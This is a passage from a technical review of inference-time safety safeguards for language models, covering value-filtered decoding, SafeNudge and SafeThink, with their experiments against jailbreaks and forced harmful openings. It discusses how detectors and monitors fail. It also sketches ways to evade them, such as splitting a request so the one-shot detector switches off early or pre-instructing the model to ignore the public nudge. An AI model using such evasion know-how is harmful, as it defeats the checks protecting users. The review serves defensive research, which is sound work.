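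3. A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 36 chance of ever reaching £36. Ville's inequality states this for any target and any non-negative martingale.
4. V falls below c exactly when S rises above (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p). With c = 0.2 and p = 0.9, that target is 4 × 9 = 36, and 1/36 is the 2.8% above.

For a mixture of prompts, the average in the formula equals the overall share of unsafe answers divided by the overall share of safe ones. This is because each prompt contributes safe answers in proportion to p, which cancels the p in the denominator. If a model answers safely 86% of the time, this ratio is 0.14/0.86, and the limit at c = 0.2 is about 4.1%.

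The limit therefore describes how much the filter affects ordinary users. It becomes useless when a jailbreak has pushed a prompt's p down to 0.1, but this matters little because the operator wants to change most answers to that prompt. Protection against the jailbreak depends on the first result, and therefore on how accurately the software estimates V and whether it can find an allowed token.

### Estimating the value

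Nobody can calculate V exactly, because that would mean considering every way the answer could continue. Einbinder and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate it from the model's hidden states. They had the model answer 5,000 prompts 16 or 24 times each, depending on the dataset, and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to label the finished answers. As in FUDGE, they gave each partial answer the label of the complete answer it came from.

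The classifier ranked answers well, but its probabilities were less accurate. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random safe answer above a random unsafe one, was around 0.95. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual rates by an average of 13 to 20 percentage points, so a threshold of 0.2 on its scale may not correspond to a true value of 0.2. When given only the first quarter of each answer, it detected just 53% of unsafe answers in BeaverTails, one of the three datasets, at a cutoff of 0.5.

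The martingale proof no longer applies when the values are estimated, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold, c, from data using conformal risk control. They collect safe answers from the unmodified model and record the lowest estimated value in each. They choose the highest c that disturbs no more than a target share, α, of those answers, with a small correction for sample size. With 860 safe answers and a target of 5%, at most 42 answers can fall below the threshold.

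This restores the limit on unnecessary changes for any classifier, provided that new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. It doesn't restore the first result, because a classifier that gave random scores would also meet the 5% target, but we couldn't expect its filter to make answers safer. Jailbreak prompts are also unlikely to resemble the calibration prompts, and an attacker could search for wording that makes the classifier overestimate V. *Immune* acknowledges that an attacker could similarly target its reward model.

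*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) proves that its method, InferenceGuard, gives safe answers with a probability approaching one. The calibrated threshold has no such guarantee, because it only controls changes to safe answers. InferenceGuard treats safety as a constraint and can guide decoding with a small network that reads the model's internal states.

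Einbinder and colleagues expected the filter to withstand errors in V better than the exponential rule, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold c. They showed that under the exponential rule, errors of up to η can shift as much as tanh(λη/2) of the probability between tokens, which is 46% for λ = 10 and η = 0.1. Errors of that size wouldn't change the filter's result at all if no token had a true value within 0.1 of c. But if most of the probability belonged to tokens with values close to c, small errors could change the result completely.

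### The experiments

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on three base models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, which researchers use to train and test safer assistants. They compared the filter with ordinary decoding, ARGS and two versions of the exponential rule (controlled decoding and CARDS), but not with FUDGE. All the safeguards they tested used the same estimates of V.

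These are not jailbreak tests. The study names no jailbreak attack or test set, and the prompts it prints are undisguised requests, such as how to open all the fire hydrants in town. The prompt collections may include some trick questions, but the study doesn't report results for them separately. In one set of tests, 76% to 86% of answers were safe without a safeguard, so p was usually far higher than it would be under a successful jailbreak.

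In one successful example, someone asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. The base model offered advice "perhaps for storytelling or filmmaking purposes", including planning ahead to avoid getting caught. With the filter, the answer began the same way but then gave tips on appraising and collecting jewellery.

The results on HH-RLHF show how much disturbance it takes to improve safety. Without the filter, 84% of answers were safe.

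| Target limit on disturbed safe answers (α) | Safe | Helpful | Identical to the base model's answer | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

With a 5% limit on the share of safe answers changed, the filter brought no measurable improvement. It still changed about 17% of all answers. Safe answers can account for only about 4 percentage points of that if the limit held, as it closely did in the tests, so the filter seems to have changed most of the unsafe answers. However, the judge still labelled many of the new versions unsafe. To get 93.5% safe answers, Einbinder and colleagues had to allow changes to 45% of the safe ones. With exact values, a threshold of 0.2 would make every answer safe and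 change only about 4% of safe answers, so the changes to safe answers in practice come largely from errors in the estimates.

Disturbing an answer may change only its wording, but it can also make a safe answer unsafe. Einbinder and colleagues showed three examples of this. In one, the base model was asked how to make Molotov cocktails, and it declined and suggested learning about their history. With the filter at the 25% target, the answer went on to describe how to make one.

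The fall in helpfulness is also hard to interpret because the judge had instructions to count help with a crime as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful. Part of the fall may come from the model answering fewer harmful requests.

The filter changed the model's answers less than the other safeguards did. Einbinder and colleagues report that those safeguards changed every answer. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as they did, and sometimes better, but it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. The same Llama model labelled the classifier's training data and judged the final answers, so the tests partly measure how well the classifier learned to predict that model's judgments. The researchers checked 280 of the Llama model's labels themselves and agreed with 91.4% of them.

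They also added random errors to the estimates of V, and the filter produced more safe answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. On PKU-SafeRLHF, without added errors, 93.5% of answers were safe with the filter and 79.5% with controlled decoding. At the second-highest error level, 85.0% were safe with the filter and 82.5% with controlled decoding. But controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, its weakest setting in the main tests, which can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%. The researchers chose the settings to put both methods under a similar constraint, but the comparison provides little evidence of how well the exponential rule works at full strength.

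The closest evidence on jailbreaks comes from *Immune*, which *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes as substantially reducing attack success with a modest loss of usefulness. But *Immune* uses the exponential rule, so this isn't evidence for the filter.

### When no acceptable token remains

Both the filter and its safety proof need at least one possible next token with V of at least c at every step. Einbinder and colleagues call this assumption mild when c is not too large. If the values are exact, the assumption can fail only at the first token. An accepted token's V is at least c and equals the average V of the tokens that could follow it, so at least one of those tokens must also have V of at least c. The same reasoning covers the first token if p is at least c, but if a jailbreak has pushed p below c, there may be no acceptable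 first token.

Even if one exists, the software has to find it. Einbinder and colleagues' version doesn't search the vocabulary. It draws a token from the base model, accepts it if it passes, and otherwise draws up to 39 more. Tokens with V of at least c can have a combined probability of at most p/c, since a larger share would make the average higher than p. The table shows what this allows at c = 0.2:

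| Chance of a safe answer without the filter (p) | Highest possible probability of acceptable first tokens | Highest possible chance of drawing one in 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 18% |

The jailbroken example is easier because V is high after "Sorry", but that token has a probability of only 5%, so the software would fail to draw it in 40 attempts about 13% of the time.

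If every draw fails, the software uses the token with the highest estimated value, even though that value is below the threshold. The published method then continues the answer, although it could stop and refuse instead. In the HH-RLHF tests, this fallback rate was 0.5% at the 5% target, 4.5% at the 45% target and 68% at the 85% target. It stayed below 10% on the other two datasets. Changing the number of draws between 10 and 80 made no clear difference to safety or helpfulness.

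Those low rates come from prompts that the models mostly answered safely. Filtering is harder when the answer is forced to begin with harmful words. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, forcing 25 harmful tokens at the start reduced refusal rates to below 10% in most models. If only refusals count as safe, V after such an opening averages less than 0.1 in those models, already below a threshold of 0.2. If the judge also evaluates the forced words and they are harmful enough by themselves, V is 0 for every continuation and no token can pass the filter.

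Among earlier filters, GeDi handles this problem by always keeping some tokens, although they may be poor ones, and LLMSafeGuard goes back and tries another route. A similar limit applies to the method in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which uses control theory to keep a model's internal path at a set distance from toxic text. The paper proves that a safe correction exists only under certain conditions on the model and the toxicity classifier, and it tests the method in simulations on a small model. Einbinder and colleagues have not published a measurement of how often the 40 draws in value-filtered decoding contain an acceptable token on real jailbreaks.

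## SafeNudge: inserting a hidden sentence when an answer turns unsafe

Value-filtered decoding can get stuck after a forced opening because there may be no acceptable next token to choose. SafeNudge avoids this by adding its own text to the answer. A detector scores the answer as the model writes it. If the score gets too high, the software inserts a sentence in the model's voice that apologises for an unsafe answer and promises a safe one. This sentence stays in the model's context as it continues the answer, but is hidden from the user.

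Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025) report that SafeNudge reduces successful jailbreaks by 28.1% to 37.3%, with minimal delay and little effect on fluency.

### From nudging people to nudging models

In behavioural economics, a nudge is a small intervention meant to influence a person's decision. Researchers have used nudges to increase vaccination and encourage healthier eating.

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, applied this idea to language models to save on training. They wanted a large base model to follow instructions about as well as its chat version does, but without training it. A much smaller chat model helps out wherever the large model is unsure:

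1. The large model writes until the probability of its top-ranked next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
2. The small model supplies one word.
3. The large model continues from that word until it is unsure again.

This works because base and chat models mostly agree on the next token, and base models tend to be unsure where they disagree. Fei and colleagues counted a disagreement wherever the chat model's first choice was not among the base model's top three. For Llama-2-70B on school mathematics problems, the base model's top probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but those included over 80% of the disagreements. With help from a chat model a tenth of its size, the base Llama-2-70B averaged 57.9% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 56.7% for its chat version. The small model supplied about 10% of the tokens and added about 15% to the running cost.

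GPT-4o also rated the base models' answers as safer with the small model's help, but Fei and colleagues weren't trying to stop jailbreaks. Uncertainty would probably be a poor trigger for that. Lyu and colleagues found that once a harmful answer is under way, its next tokens become much more probable, so the model is least likely to be uncertain when it most needs correcting. The small model also adds mostly formatting and transitions. In one example it first added "Sure,", the opening that many jailbreaks try to produce.

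SafeNudge therefore intervenes when a harm detector flags the answer rather than when the model is uncertain, and it inserts a fixed sentence rather than a small model's suggestions. Fonseca and colleagues say they chose words that Fei and colleagues had shown to make answers safer. But the main experiments in *Nudging* used whatever word the small model produced, so they are weak evidence that any particular safety sentence works.

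Fei and colleagues warned that someone could use a small harmful model to nudge a large one toward harmful answers. Forcing the large model to begin its answer with chosen words does much the same thing without the small model.

### What happens when the detector fires

SafeNudge works as follows:

1. The model writes its first five tokens without any checks.
2. After each further token, the detector gives the prompt and the unfinished answer a harm score, G, between 0 and 1.
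3. If G is above the threshold, τ, the software removes the latest token and inserts the nudge.
4. It then repeats the last few tokens from before the nudge, so that the text the user sees will join up smoothly.
5. The detector switches off, and the model writes the rest of the answer.

The nudge begins "Sorry, I was about to generate an unsafe response" and continues with a promise of a response that is "very safe and cannot be used to harm society".

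In one example, the user asked for a tutorial on stealing credit card information. The model agreed and started a new sentence with "This guide is", at which point the detector fired. If the software repeats three words, the two versions of the text look like this:

```
What the model continues from:   ... This guide is [nudge] This guide is
What the user sees:              ... This guide is
```

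The model then wrote that the guide was for general information about the dangers of these activities, and described common scams such as phishing emails. Without the nudge, it had started to explain how to watch a cardholder without being noticed.

Fonseca and colleagues describe SafeNudge as a combination of nudging and controlled text generation. Like controlled text generation, it uses an outside score, but it doesn't use it to reweight the tokens. The nudge changes their probabilities indirectly, by becoming part of the context. SafeNudge deletes only the latest token, so the user still sees the model agree to write the tutorial. The harmful beginning also stays in the model's context, and the repeated words may pull the model back towards the original answer.

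Fonseca and colleagues call an answer τ-safe if its score stays below the threshold throughout:

```
G(prompt, first t tokens of the answer) < τ    for every t
```

SafeNudge doesn't guarantee this. Its definition of a nudge requires only that the nudge doesn't raise the harm score of the continuation, and nothing checks the answer once the detector is off. Repeated nudges might get closer to the definition, but the preprint *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (2025) explains that allowing several could slow the model down, so SafeNudge uses one.

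### The two detectors

The first detector is a small neural network that takes as input the model's final-layer hidden state for the latest token. The model already computes this state to choose its next token, so the only extra work is running the small network.

Fonseca and colleagues trained the classifier on 3,900 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five for each prompt. The prompts were 260 harmful requests from AdvBench, a harmless rewrite of each one, and 260 ordinary tasks from IFEval. In one rewrite, a request for a plan to steal from a charity became a request for a plan to donate to one. The rewrites add harmless answers that closely resemble harmful ones to the training data. On answers held back from training, the classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, and 88% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

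Some of the training labels are probably wrong. Exactly a third of the answers were labelled "unsafe", which means every answer to an AdvBench request counted as harmful. In the later tests, however, a separate judge found 21% of the same model's answers to such requests harmless, even with a forced opening. The hidden state also contains information about the prompt, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise harmful requests instead of harmful answers. That would help on AdvBench, where the requests are undisguised, but less so on a jailbreak that hides the request. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier struggles with unfamiliar jailbreaks. It also works only with the model whose hidden states it was trained on.

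The second detector, WildGuard, is a separate language model that classifies text. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained it on about 87,000 examples, which cover 13 categories of risk and include both jailbreaks and harmless prompts that look like them. It reads text, so it can monitor any model, but it has to process that text separately each time. In one test of harm detection, WildGuard had an F1 score of 94.7, compared with 82.0 for Llama Guard, another classifier. F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 100 is perfect. People don't always agree on what is harmful. Three annotators who labelled Rao and colleagues' test answers had an agreement score of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

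WildGuard was trained on complete answers, and the small classifier seems to have been too, since its training set had one hidden state per answer. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Judgment to Interference* that detectors trained on complete answers do worse on unfinished text and tend to react late. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that some existing detectors wait for more context while others overreact to incomplete answers.

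Yet the small classifier flagged jailbroken answers within their first 5 to 20 tokens, which surprised Fonseca and colleagues. The early detection may be partly due to the forced openings, which repeat the request, as in "Sure, here is a tutorial on how to steal credit card information". In both of the paper's examples, the nudge comes just after such a sentence. A disguised jailbreak such as ReNeLLM might give the detector much less evidence that the answer is unsafe.

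### Choosing the threshold

A low τ catches more harmful answers but interrupts more harmless ones. The small classifier flagged a high share of jailbroken answers until τ reached about 0.8, after which the share dropped sharply. It flagged a low share of ordinary answers once τ was above 0.2. Fonseca and colleagues therefore suggest a value between 0.2 and 0.8, and used 0.5 in their main tests.

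A long answer gives the detector many chances to make a mistake. If each check had a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checks would be 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. Real checks are far from independent, because each one sees nearly the same text as the last, and the scores for ordinary answers generally stayed at or below 0.2. Li and colleagues' detector, which stops harmful answers, can guard against isolated errors by waiting until it has flagged a set number of tokens, but this lets more of a harmful answer through first.

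Fonseca and colleagues present the adjustable threshold as one of SafeNudge's main advantages, but they measure how harmful the answers are after the nudge only at τ = 0.5. At other thresholds, they measure only how often the detector fires. The small classifier already flags most jailbroken answers at τ = 0.5, so lowering the threshold might not make the answers much safer.

### How much the nudge helped

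In the main test, Fonseca and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an "uncensored" variant of it on 260 AdvBench requests and 260 IFEval tasks that weren't in the classifier's training data. Every answer to an AdvBench request began with a forced opening. WildGuard and Llama Guard both judged the answers.

The researchers compared SafeNudge with two other methods, self-reflection and c-FUDGE. In self-reflection, the model finishes its answer, is prompted to judge whether the answer is safe, and replaces it with a refusal if it isn't. c-FUDGE, their adaptation of FUDGE, bans any likely next token that would raise the harm score above τ. If that rules out every candidate, it picks the one with the lowest score.

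The figures for harm, perplexity and time in this table come from the AdvBench requests:

| Model | Safeguard | Harmful (WildGuard) | Harmful (Llama Guard) | IFEval score | Perplexity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 78.8% | 55.4% | 60.8% | 5.4 | 0.226 |
| Standard | c-FUDGE | 71.5% | 45.4% | 56.2% | 20.2 | 0.647 |
| Standard | Self-reflection | 21.5% | 13.1% | 48.5% | 17.2 | 4.608 |
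| Standard | SafeNudge, small classifier | 45.0% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 6.6 | 0.295 |
| Standard | SafeNudge, WildGuard | 41.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 6.1 | 0.243 |
| Uncensored | None | 98.5% | 82.7% | 60.0% | 3.6 | 0.238 |
| Uncensored | c-FUDGE | 97.7% | 73.8% | 53.8% | 13.4 | 0.686 |
| Uncensored | Self-reflection | 35.0% | 27.7% | 45.8% | 14.3 | 4.677 |
| Uncensored | SafeNudge, small classifier | 93.5% | 72.3% | 56.9% | 3.8 | 0.325 |
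| Uncensored | SafeNudge, WildGuard | 93.5% | 69.6% | 61.2% | 3.4 | 0.253 |

With WildGuard as the detector, SafeNudge cut the standard model's share of harmful answers from 78.8% to 41.5% as judged by WildGuard, and from 55.4% to 27.3% as judged by Llama Guard. The headline reductions of 37.3% and 28.1% are these differences in percentage points. In relative terms, SafeNudge removed about half of the harmful answers, between 43% and 55% depending on the detector and the judge.

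WildGuard is both a detector and a judge in these tests, which could favour the version of SafeNudge that uses it. An answer that WildGuard mislabels as safe would get past the detector and then also count as safe in the results. The version using WildGuard is ahead by nine answers out of 260 when WildGuard is the judge, but the version using the small classifier is ahead by six when Llama Guard is the judge. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that either detector is better. The overall improvement is much larger and appears with both judges.

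The average also depends heavily on one type of request, since 166 of the 260 concern non-violent crimes. In that category, the share of answers rated harmful by WildGuard fell from 87% to 52% when SafeNudge used the small classifier, and to 47% when it used WildGuard. Results for the smaller categories are less certain. For the 15 requests about weapons such as bombs, the version of SafeNudge using WildGuard reduced the share of answers rated harmful by WildGuard from 80% to 40%, but the share rated harmful by Llama Guard stayed at 47%.

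c-FUDGE did much worse than SafeNudge. Its rule is close to that of value-filtered decoding, so this is some evidence that filtering tokens is difficult after a forced opening. It isn't a fair test of value-filtered decoding itself, whose classifier learned to predict how an unfinished answer would turn out.

Self-reflection left far fewer harmful answers than SafeNudge did, with the advantage that it checks the complete answer and can replace all of it. But it also lowered the IFEval score by 12.3 points, more than twice as much as SafeNudge did.

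### Why half of the harmful answers remain

A harmful answer can get through SafeNudge because the detector, a small classifier, misses it, or because the nudge fails to make the answer safe. The results suggest that the second is more common. The detector caught 97% of the harmful answers in a held-out set. If it did about as well in the main test, nearly all the harmful answers there got a nudge, and more than half of them stayed harmful.

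The uncensored model gives clearer evidence. The share of its answers that WildGuard judged harmful fell only from 98.5% to 93.5%. The small classifier may have missed harm in this model because it was trained on the standard model's hidden states, but the rate was also 93.5% when WildGuard, which doesn't use hidden states, triggered the nudges. The timings also indicate that WildGuard did trigger them. Text generation is slow while WildGuard checks every token and speeds up once a nudge switches it off. The uncensored model took 0.911 seconds per token on ordinary tasks, where nudges are rare, but only 0.253 on the harmful requests. The nudges must therefore have come early in most of those answers, and the model continued to answer harmfully after them.

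SafeNudge therefore seems to rely on the model's existing safety training. The inserted sentence can steer a standard model back toward a safe answer, but it is unlikely to work on a model trained to comply with everything. SafeDecoding had a similar problem with Dolphin, another uncensored model. This makes SafeNudge less useful for making openly available uncensored models safer.

Even on the standard model, the nudge is much weaker than a refusal at the start of an answer, which kept nearly all of a base model's answers safe in Qi and colleagues' tests. Those tests used different models and requests, but the task also differed. A model that has refused can stop there, whereas SafeNudge makes the model continue on the same subject right after it has agreed to help.

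Fonseca and colleagues tested only one nudge. They suggest that a computer search like the one GCG uses to find jailbreak strings could find a better nudge.

### What it costs on ordinary tasks

On the standard model, the IFEval score fell from 60.8% to 55.0% with the small classifier and to 55.8% with WildGuard, which means 15 and 13 fewer of the 260 tasks were completed correctly. If the software made the same random choices with and without SafeNudge, an answer could change only when the detector fired, so the small classifier must have raised a false alarm on at least 15 tasks, or about 6%. If the random choices differed, chance alone could explain drops of this size. The second explanation would fit the WildGuard results better, because WildGuard rarely fired on these tasks and the uncensored model's score rose slightly with it.

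IFEval is also an easy test of false alarms. The small classifier's training data included answers to other IFEval tasks as examples of harmless text, and few IFEval answers sound dangerous. XSTest would be a harder test, but Fonseca and colleagues didn't use it.

The claim of minimal delay holds for one detector but not for the other, WildGuard. Fonseca and colleagues cite an increase from 0.226 to 0.243 seconds per token, which is the result for WildGuard on harmful requests. On ordinary tasks, WildGuard raised the time from 0.264 to 0.929 seconds per token, so a 250-token answer would take nearly four minutes instead of just over one. The delay falls mainly on ordinary users because, according to the appendix, WildGuard triggers early and switches off when a request is harmful but usually keeps checking to the end of the answer when it is harmless.

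The small classifier is the more practical choice. On ordinary tasks, it raised the time per token from 0.264 to 0.306 seconds, or 16%. This percentage might not carry over to a commercial service. The unprotected model wrote only about four tokens per second in these tests, and the same 0.04-second delay would slow a much faster model by a far larger percentage. However, the classifier ran on an ordinary processor, and a better implementation could make it faster.

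An operator could also run the detector less often. If WildGuard checked every tenth token, its extra time would fall from about 0.67 to 0.07 seconds per token, assuming each check took as long as before. Up to nine more tokens of a harmful answer could then appear before the nudge. Fonseca and colleagues' design allows less frequent checks, but they haven't reported results for them.

Self-reflection's 4.608 seconds per token overstates the delay for users. The model writes a full answer and then replaces it with a short refusal, so the calculation divides the time for the whole answer by the few tokens in the refusal. For example, a 250-token answer takes about 57 seconds at the unprotected model's speed. Dividing that time by the length of a 12-token refusal gives about 4.7 seconds per token. The user has to wait for the whole answer, but not 20 times as long as usual.

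The effect on fluency was small for harmful requests, where perplexity rose from 5.4 to between 6.1 and 6.6. It was larger on ordinary tasks, where perplexity rose from 10.5 to 14.5 with the small classifier and to 13.2 with WildGuard. For the uncensored model with WildGuard, perplexity rose from 15.2 to 26.8. A few odd answers can raise an average like this considerably, so these increases don't mean that most answers became less fluent, but they do cast doubt on the claim that the effect is negligible.

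### Attacks that remain untested

Fonseca and colleagues tested SafeNudge only against forced openings. They didn't run GCG, PAIR or any other attack that has to get past the model's first refusal by itself, though they name HarmBench as a source of further jailbreaks for future work. SafeNudge looks for harm in the answer, so in principle it shouldn't depend on how the jailbreak works. But its detector also takes the prompt into account, and a disguised request can lead to an answer less like those in the detector's training data.

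SafeNudge nudges the model only once per answer, which an adaptive attack could exploit. For example, an attacker could ask for two things, the first of which sounds dangerous but isn't. If the detector fired on the first, it would be off by the time the model reached the second. The attacker could also tell the model in advance to ignore the nudge, since its wording is public. Nobody seems to have tested either attack.

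Other researchers could run such tests fairly easily, because the code, including the WildGuard version and c-FUDGE, is available under a permissive licence from the *SafeNudge* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software. There appears to be no published independent retest.

### Redirecting the user or refusing

Most safeguards end with a refusal, but SafeNudge tries to turn the answer into a safe one on a related subject. Fonseca and colleagues argue that this makes false alarms less harmful. If the detector wrongly flags a harmless request, the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, instead of a refusal.

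An example from Fonseca and colleagues shows a drawback of SafeNudge. A user asked for a website promoting conspiracy theories. Without SafeNudge, the model described a site called "The Illuminated Truth", with a disclaimer and an article claiming that NASA had faked a report about Mars. With SafeNudge, it described "Conspiracy Theory Exposed", a site that debunks such theories. In a published review of the preprint, Gruss (2025) objected that the second answer gives users the opposite of what they asked for. He argued that the first honours the request and handles the risk with a disclaimer. He suggested that Fonseca and colleagues discuss the problem or choose another example. They kept the example in the final version.

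The objection matters more because the nudge is hidden. The answer still begins by agreeing to provide a website that promotes conspiracy theories, and the user gets no notice that the software then redirected it. If the model refused, someone with a good reason for the request, such as a teacher preparing a lesson on misinformation, would know it had declined and could explain what they needed. After a hidden redirection, they may conclude that the model misunderstood them. On a factual question, they might not notice that anything was missing.

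Redirection may also leave more harmful answers than stopping would. If the small classifier flags nearly all harmful answers within 20 tokens, stopping there would prevent most of the harm, whereas the nudge prevents about half. Rao and colleagues reported that adding WildGuard to a chat system as a filter reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%, but they used different attacks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with SafeNudge's 41.5%. Fonseca and colleagues could have settled the question by using the same detector and threshold to stop answers, but they didn't test this. The main argument for redirection is that harmless users fare better with a nudge than with a refusal, and the test would also have shown how much better.

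A nudge probably makes more sense than stopping the answer where false alarms are common and a harmful answer would do limited damage. An operator has little reason to let the model continue with instructions on building a weapon, because one successful answer could do great harm.

Some newer systems nudge the user instead of the model. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a browser extension that uses a second model, by default from a different company, to review the conversation. The extension then displays a warning with the type of problem, its severity and a short explanation. The user can see the intervention, but because the extension doesn't change or interrupt the chatbot's answer, it can't stop someone who wants harmful instructions.

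*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies a similar detector to models that fill in tokens over repeated passes instead of writing strictly from left to right. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters checks the average hidden state of the first block of text once. If the score reaches the threshold, the software marks that block and part of the prompt for recovery. Unlike SafeNudge, this method doesn't have to leave the unsafe beginning in place.

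*SafeRI* (2026), a safeguard for models that accept images as well as text, replaces the fixed sentence with trained behaviour. Each training example consists of an unsafe answer cut off at its first clearly risky token, a short transition such as "I should stop here", and a safe continuation. When the detector fires, a small add-on to the model turns on and steers it towards this kind of correction. Because the add-on is trained on the continuation as well as the transition, it may depend less on the model's existing safety training than SafeNudge does. The transition also appears in the answer, so the user can see that the model has changed course.

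## SafeThink: correcting the first steps of a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes a series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. The model produces the trace one token at a time, so a safeguard can act on it before the answer begins. SafeThink scores each step for safety. If a step scores too low, SafeThink discards it, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the model write the step again. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method for models that accept images as well as text.

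SafeThink removes the unsafe step and can act again later in the reasoning trace, whereas SafeNudge keeps the unsafe beginning of an ordinary answer and inserts a sentence only once.

### Does reasoning make a model less safe?

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems such as mathematics questions. This training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Ghosal and colleagues compared R1-Onevision with Qwen2.5-VL, the model it is based on, using the Hades test, which pairs harmful instructions with related images, some of which contain the instruction as text. Attacks succeeded 69.07% of the time on R1-Onevision and 19.13% on Qwen2.5-VL.

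Writing a trace probably explains only part of this difference. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3, whose users can turn reasoning on or off without changing the model. Turning it on raised the share of harmful answers from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest of the four versions tested and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest. The biggest increase was 9.1 percentage points, compared with 50 points for R1-Onevision.

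Removing the trace also has a limited effect. ZeroThink, a method from *SafeChain* (2025), forces the model to leave its trace empty. In Ghosal and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average attack success rate across five models from 44.0% to only 31.1%. The training seems to have changed how these models respond to harmful requests even when they don't reason.

Reasoning does not weaken safety in every model. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared four models with their reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, three tended to comply more, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) reports that image-and-text models become harder to jailbreak when they use image tools while reasoning, even if the tool returns an unsafe image.

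SafeThink assumes that reasoning training leaves a model able to behave safely but makes it unlikely to do so under attack. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) makes a similar argument but proposes further training, so that the model judges the request before it starts its reasoning trace.

### How SafeThink replaces an unsafe step

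SafeThink repeats the following procedure for each step of the trace:

1. The model writes a candidate for the next step.
2. A safety reward model, which is a detector that gives higher scores to safer text, scores the request and the trace up to and including that step. The scale runs from −1 to 1.
3. If the score is at or above the threshold, τ, the step stays in the trace.
4. If the score is below τ, the software rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and draws three new candidates.
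5. The trace continues from one of these, presumably the one with the highest score.

Ghosal and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as the reward model and set τ to 0. They don't say what happens if all three new candidates score below the threshold.

SafeThink uses a threshold because the aim is a trace that is safe enough, not as safe as possible. The researchers call this satisficing, a term from Herbert Simon's work on how people make decisions. To check the threshold, they had one model answer 500 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, scored the responses with Llama Guard 3 and asked GPT-4 which ones were safe. The share of safe responses rose steeply as the score approached 0 and then levelled off at about 90%, so a stricter threshold would gain little. But GPT-4 still judged about one in ten responses above the threshold unsafe, so passing the monitor does not guarantee that a response is safe.

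A stricter threshold, τ = 0.3, also lowered accuracy on mathematics questions, from 65.0% to 61.4% for R1-Onevision and from 64.7% to 60.5% for another model, LlamaV-o1. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the monitor interrupting harmless reasoning.

### Choosing the phrase

To find a suitable phrase, Ghosal and colleagues showed GPT-4 examples of unsafe traces and asked for corrections of one to five tokens. They wanted a phrase that made a safe next step likely while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible:

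```
minimise     KL( next step with the phrase ‖ next step without it )
subject to   P( next step scores at least τ, given the phrase ) ≥ ρ
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ρ is the lowest acceptable chance of a safe step. They estimated that chance by drawing several candidate steps after each phrase and counting how many passed. (Their description of the algorithm compares the estimate with τ instead of ρ. This is probably a slip, since every phrase would qualify at τ = 0.)

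Traces that followed "Wait, think again" stayed below the threshold. Phrases that mentioned safety worked, and "Wait, think safely" combined the highest safety score with a low divergence. The model therefore needed to be told what to reconsider. SafeThink uses the same phrase for every request, so the software doesn't have to search for one while the model is answering.

### Why drawing more samples fails

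A simpler safeguard would leave out the phrase, draw several candidates for the next step and keep the safest. This is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidates. Ghosal and colleagues tried it on Hades with three models, and even the best of 20 candidates stayed below the threshold. With the phrase, two candidates were enough to exceed it.

The reason is that safe continuations become very rare under attack. If each candidate has a probability p of being safe, the chance of getting at least one safe candidate is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose, as an invented example, that a jailbreak has reduced p to 0.5% and the phrase raises it to 70%:

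| Candidates drawn | Chance of a safe one without the phrase | Chance of a safe one with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 70% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 91% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 97% |
| 20 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |

Without the phrase, the software would need about 480 candidates to match the 91% chance that two candidates give with it, and it would need that many at every step where the model was likely to write something harmful. Value-filtered decoding has the same problem when acceptable tokens are rare, because it also draws from the model's original probabilities.

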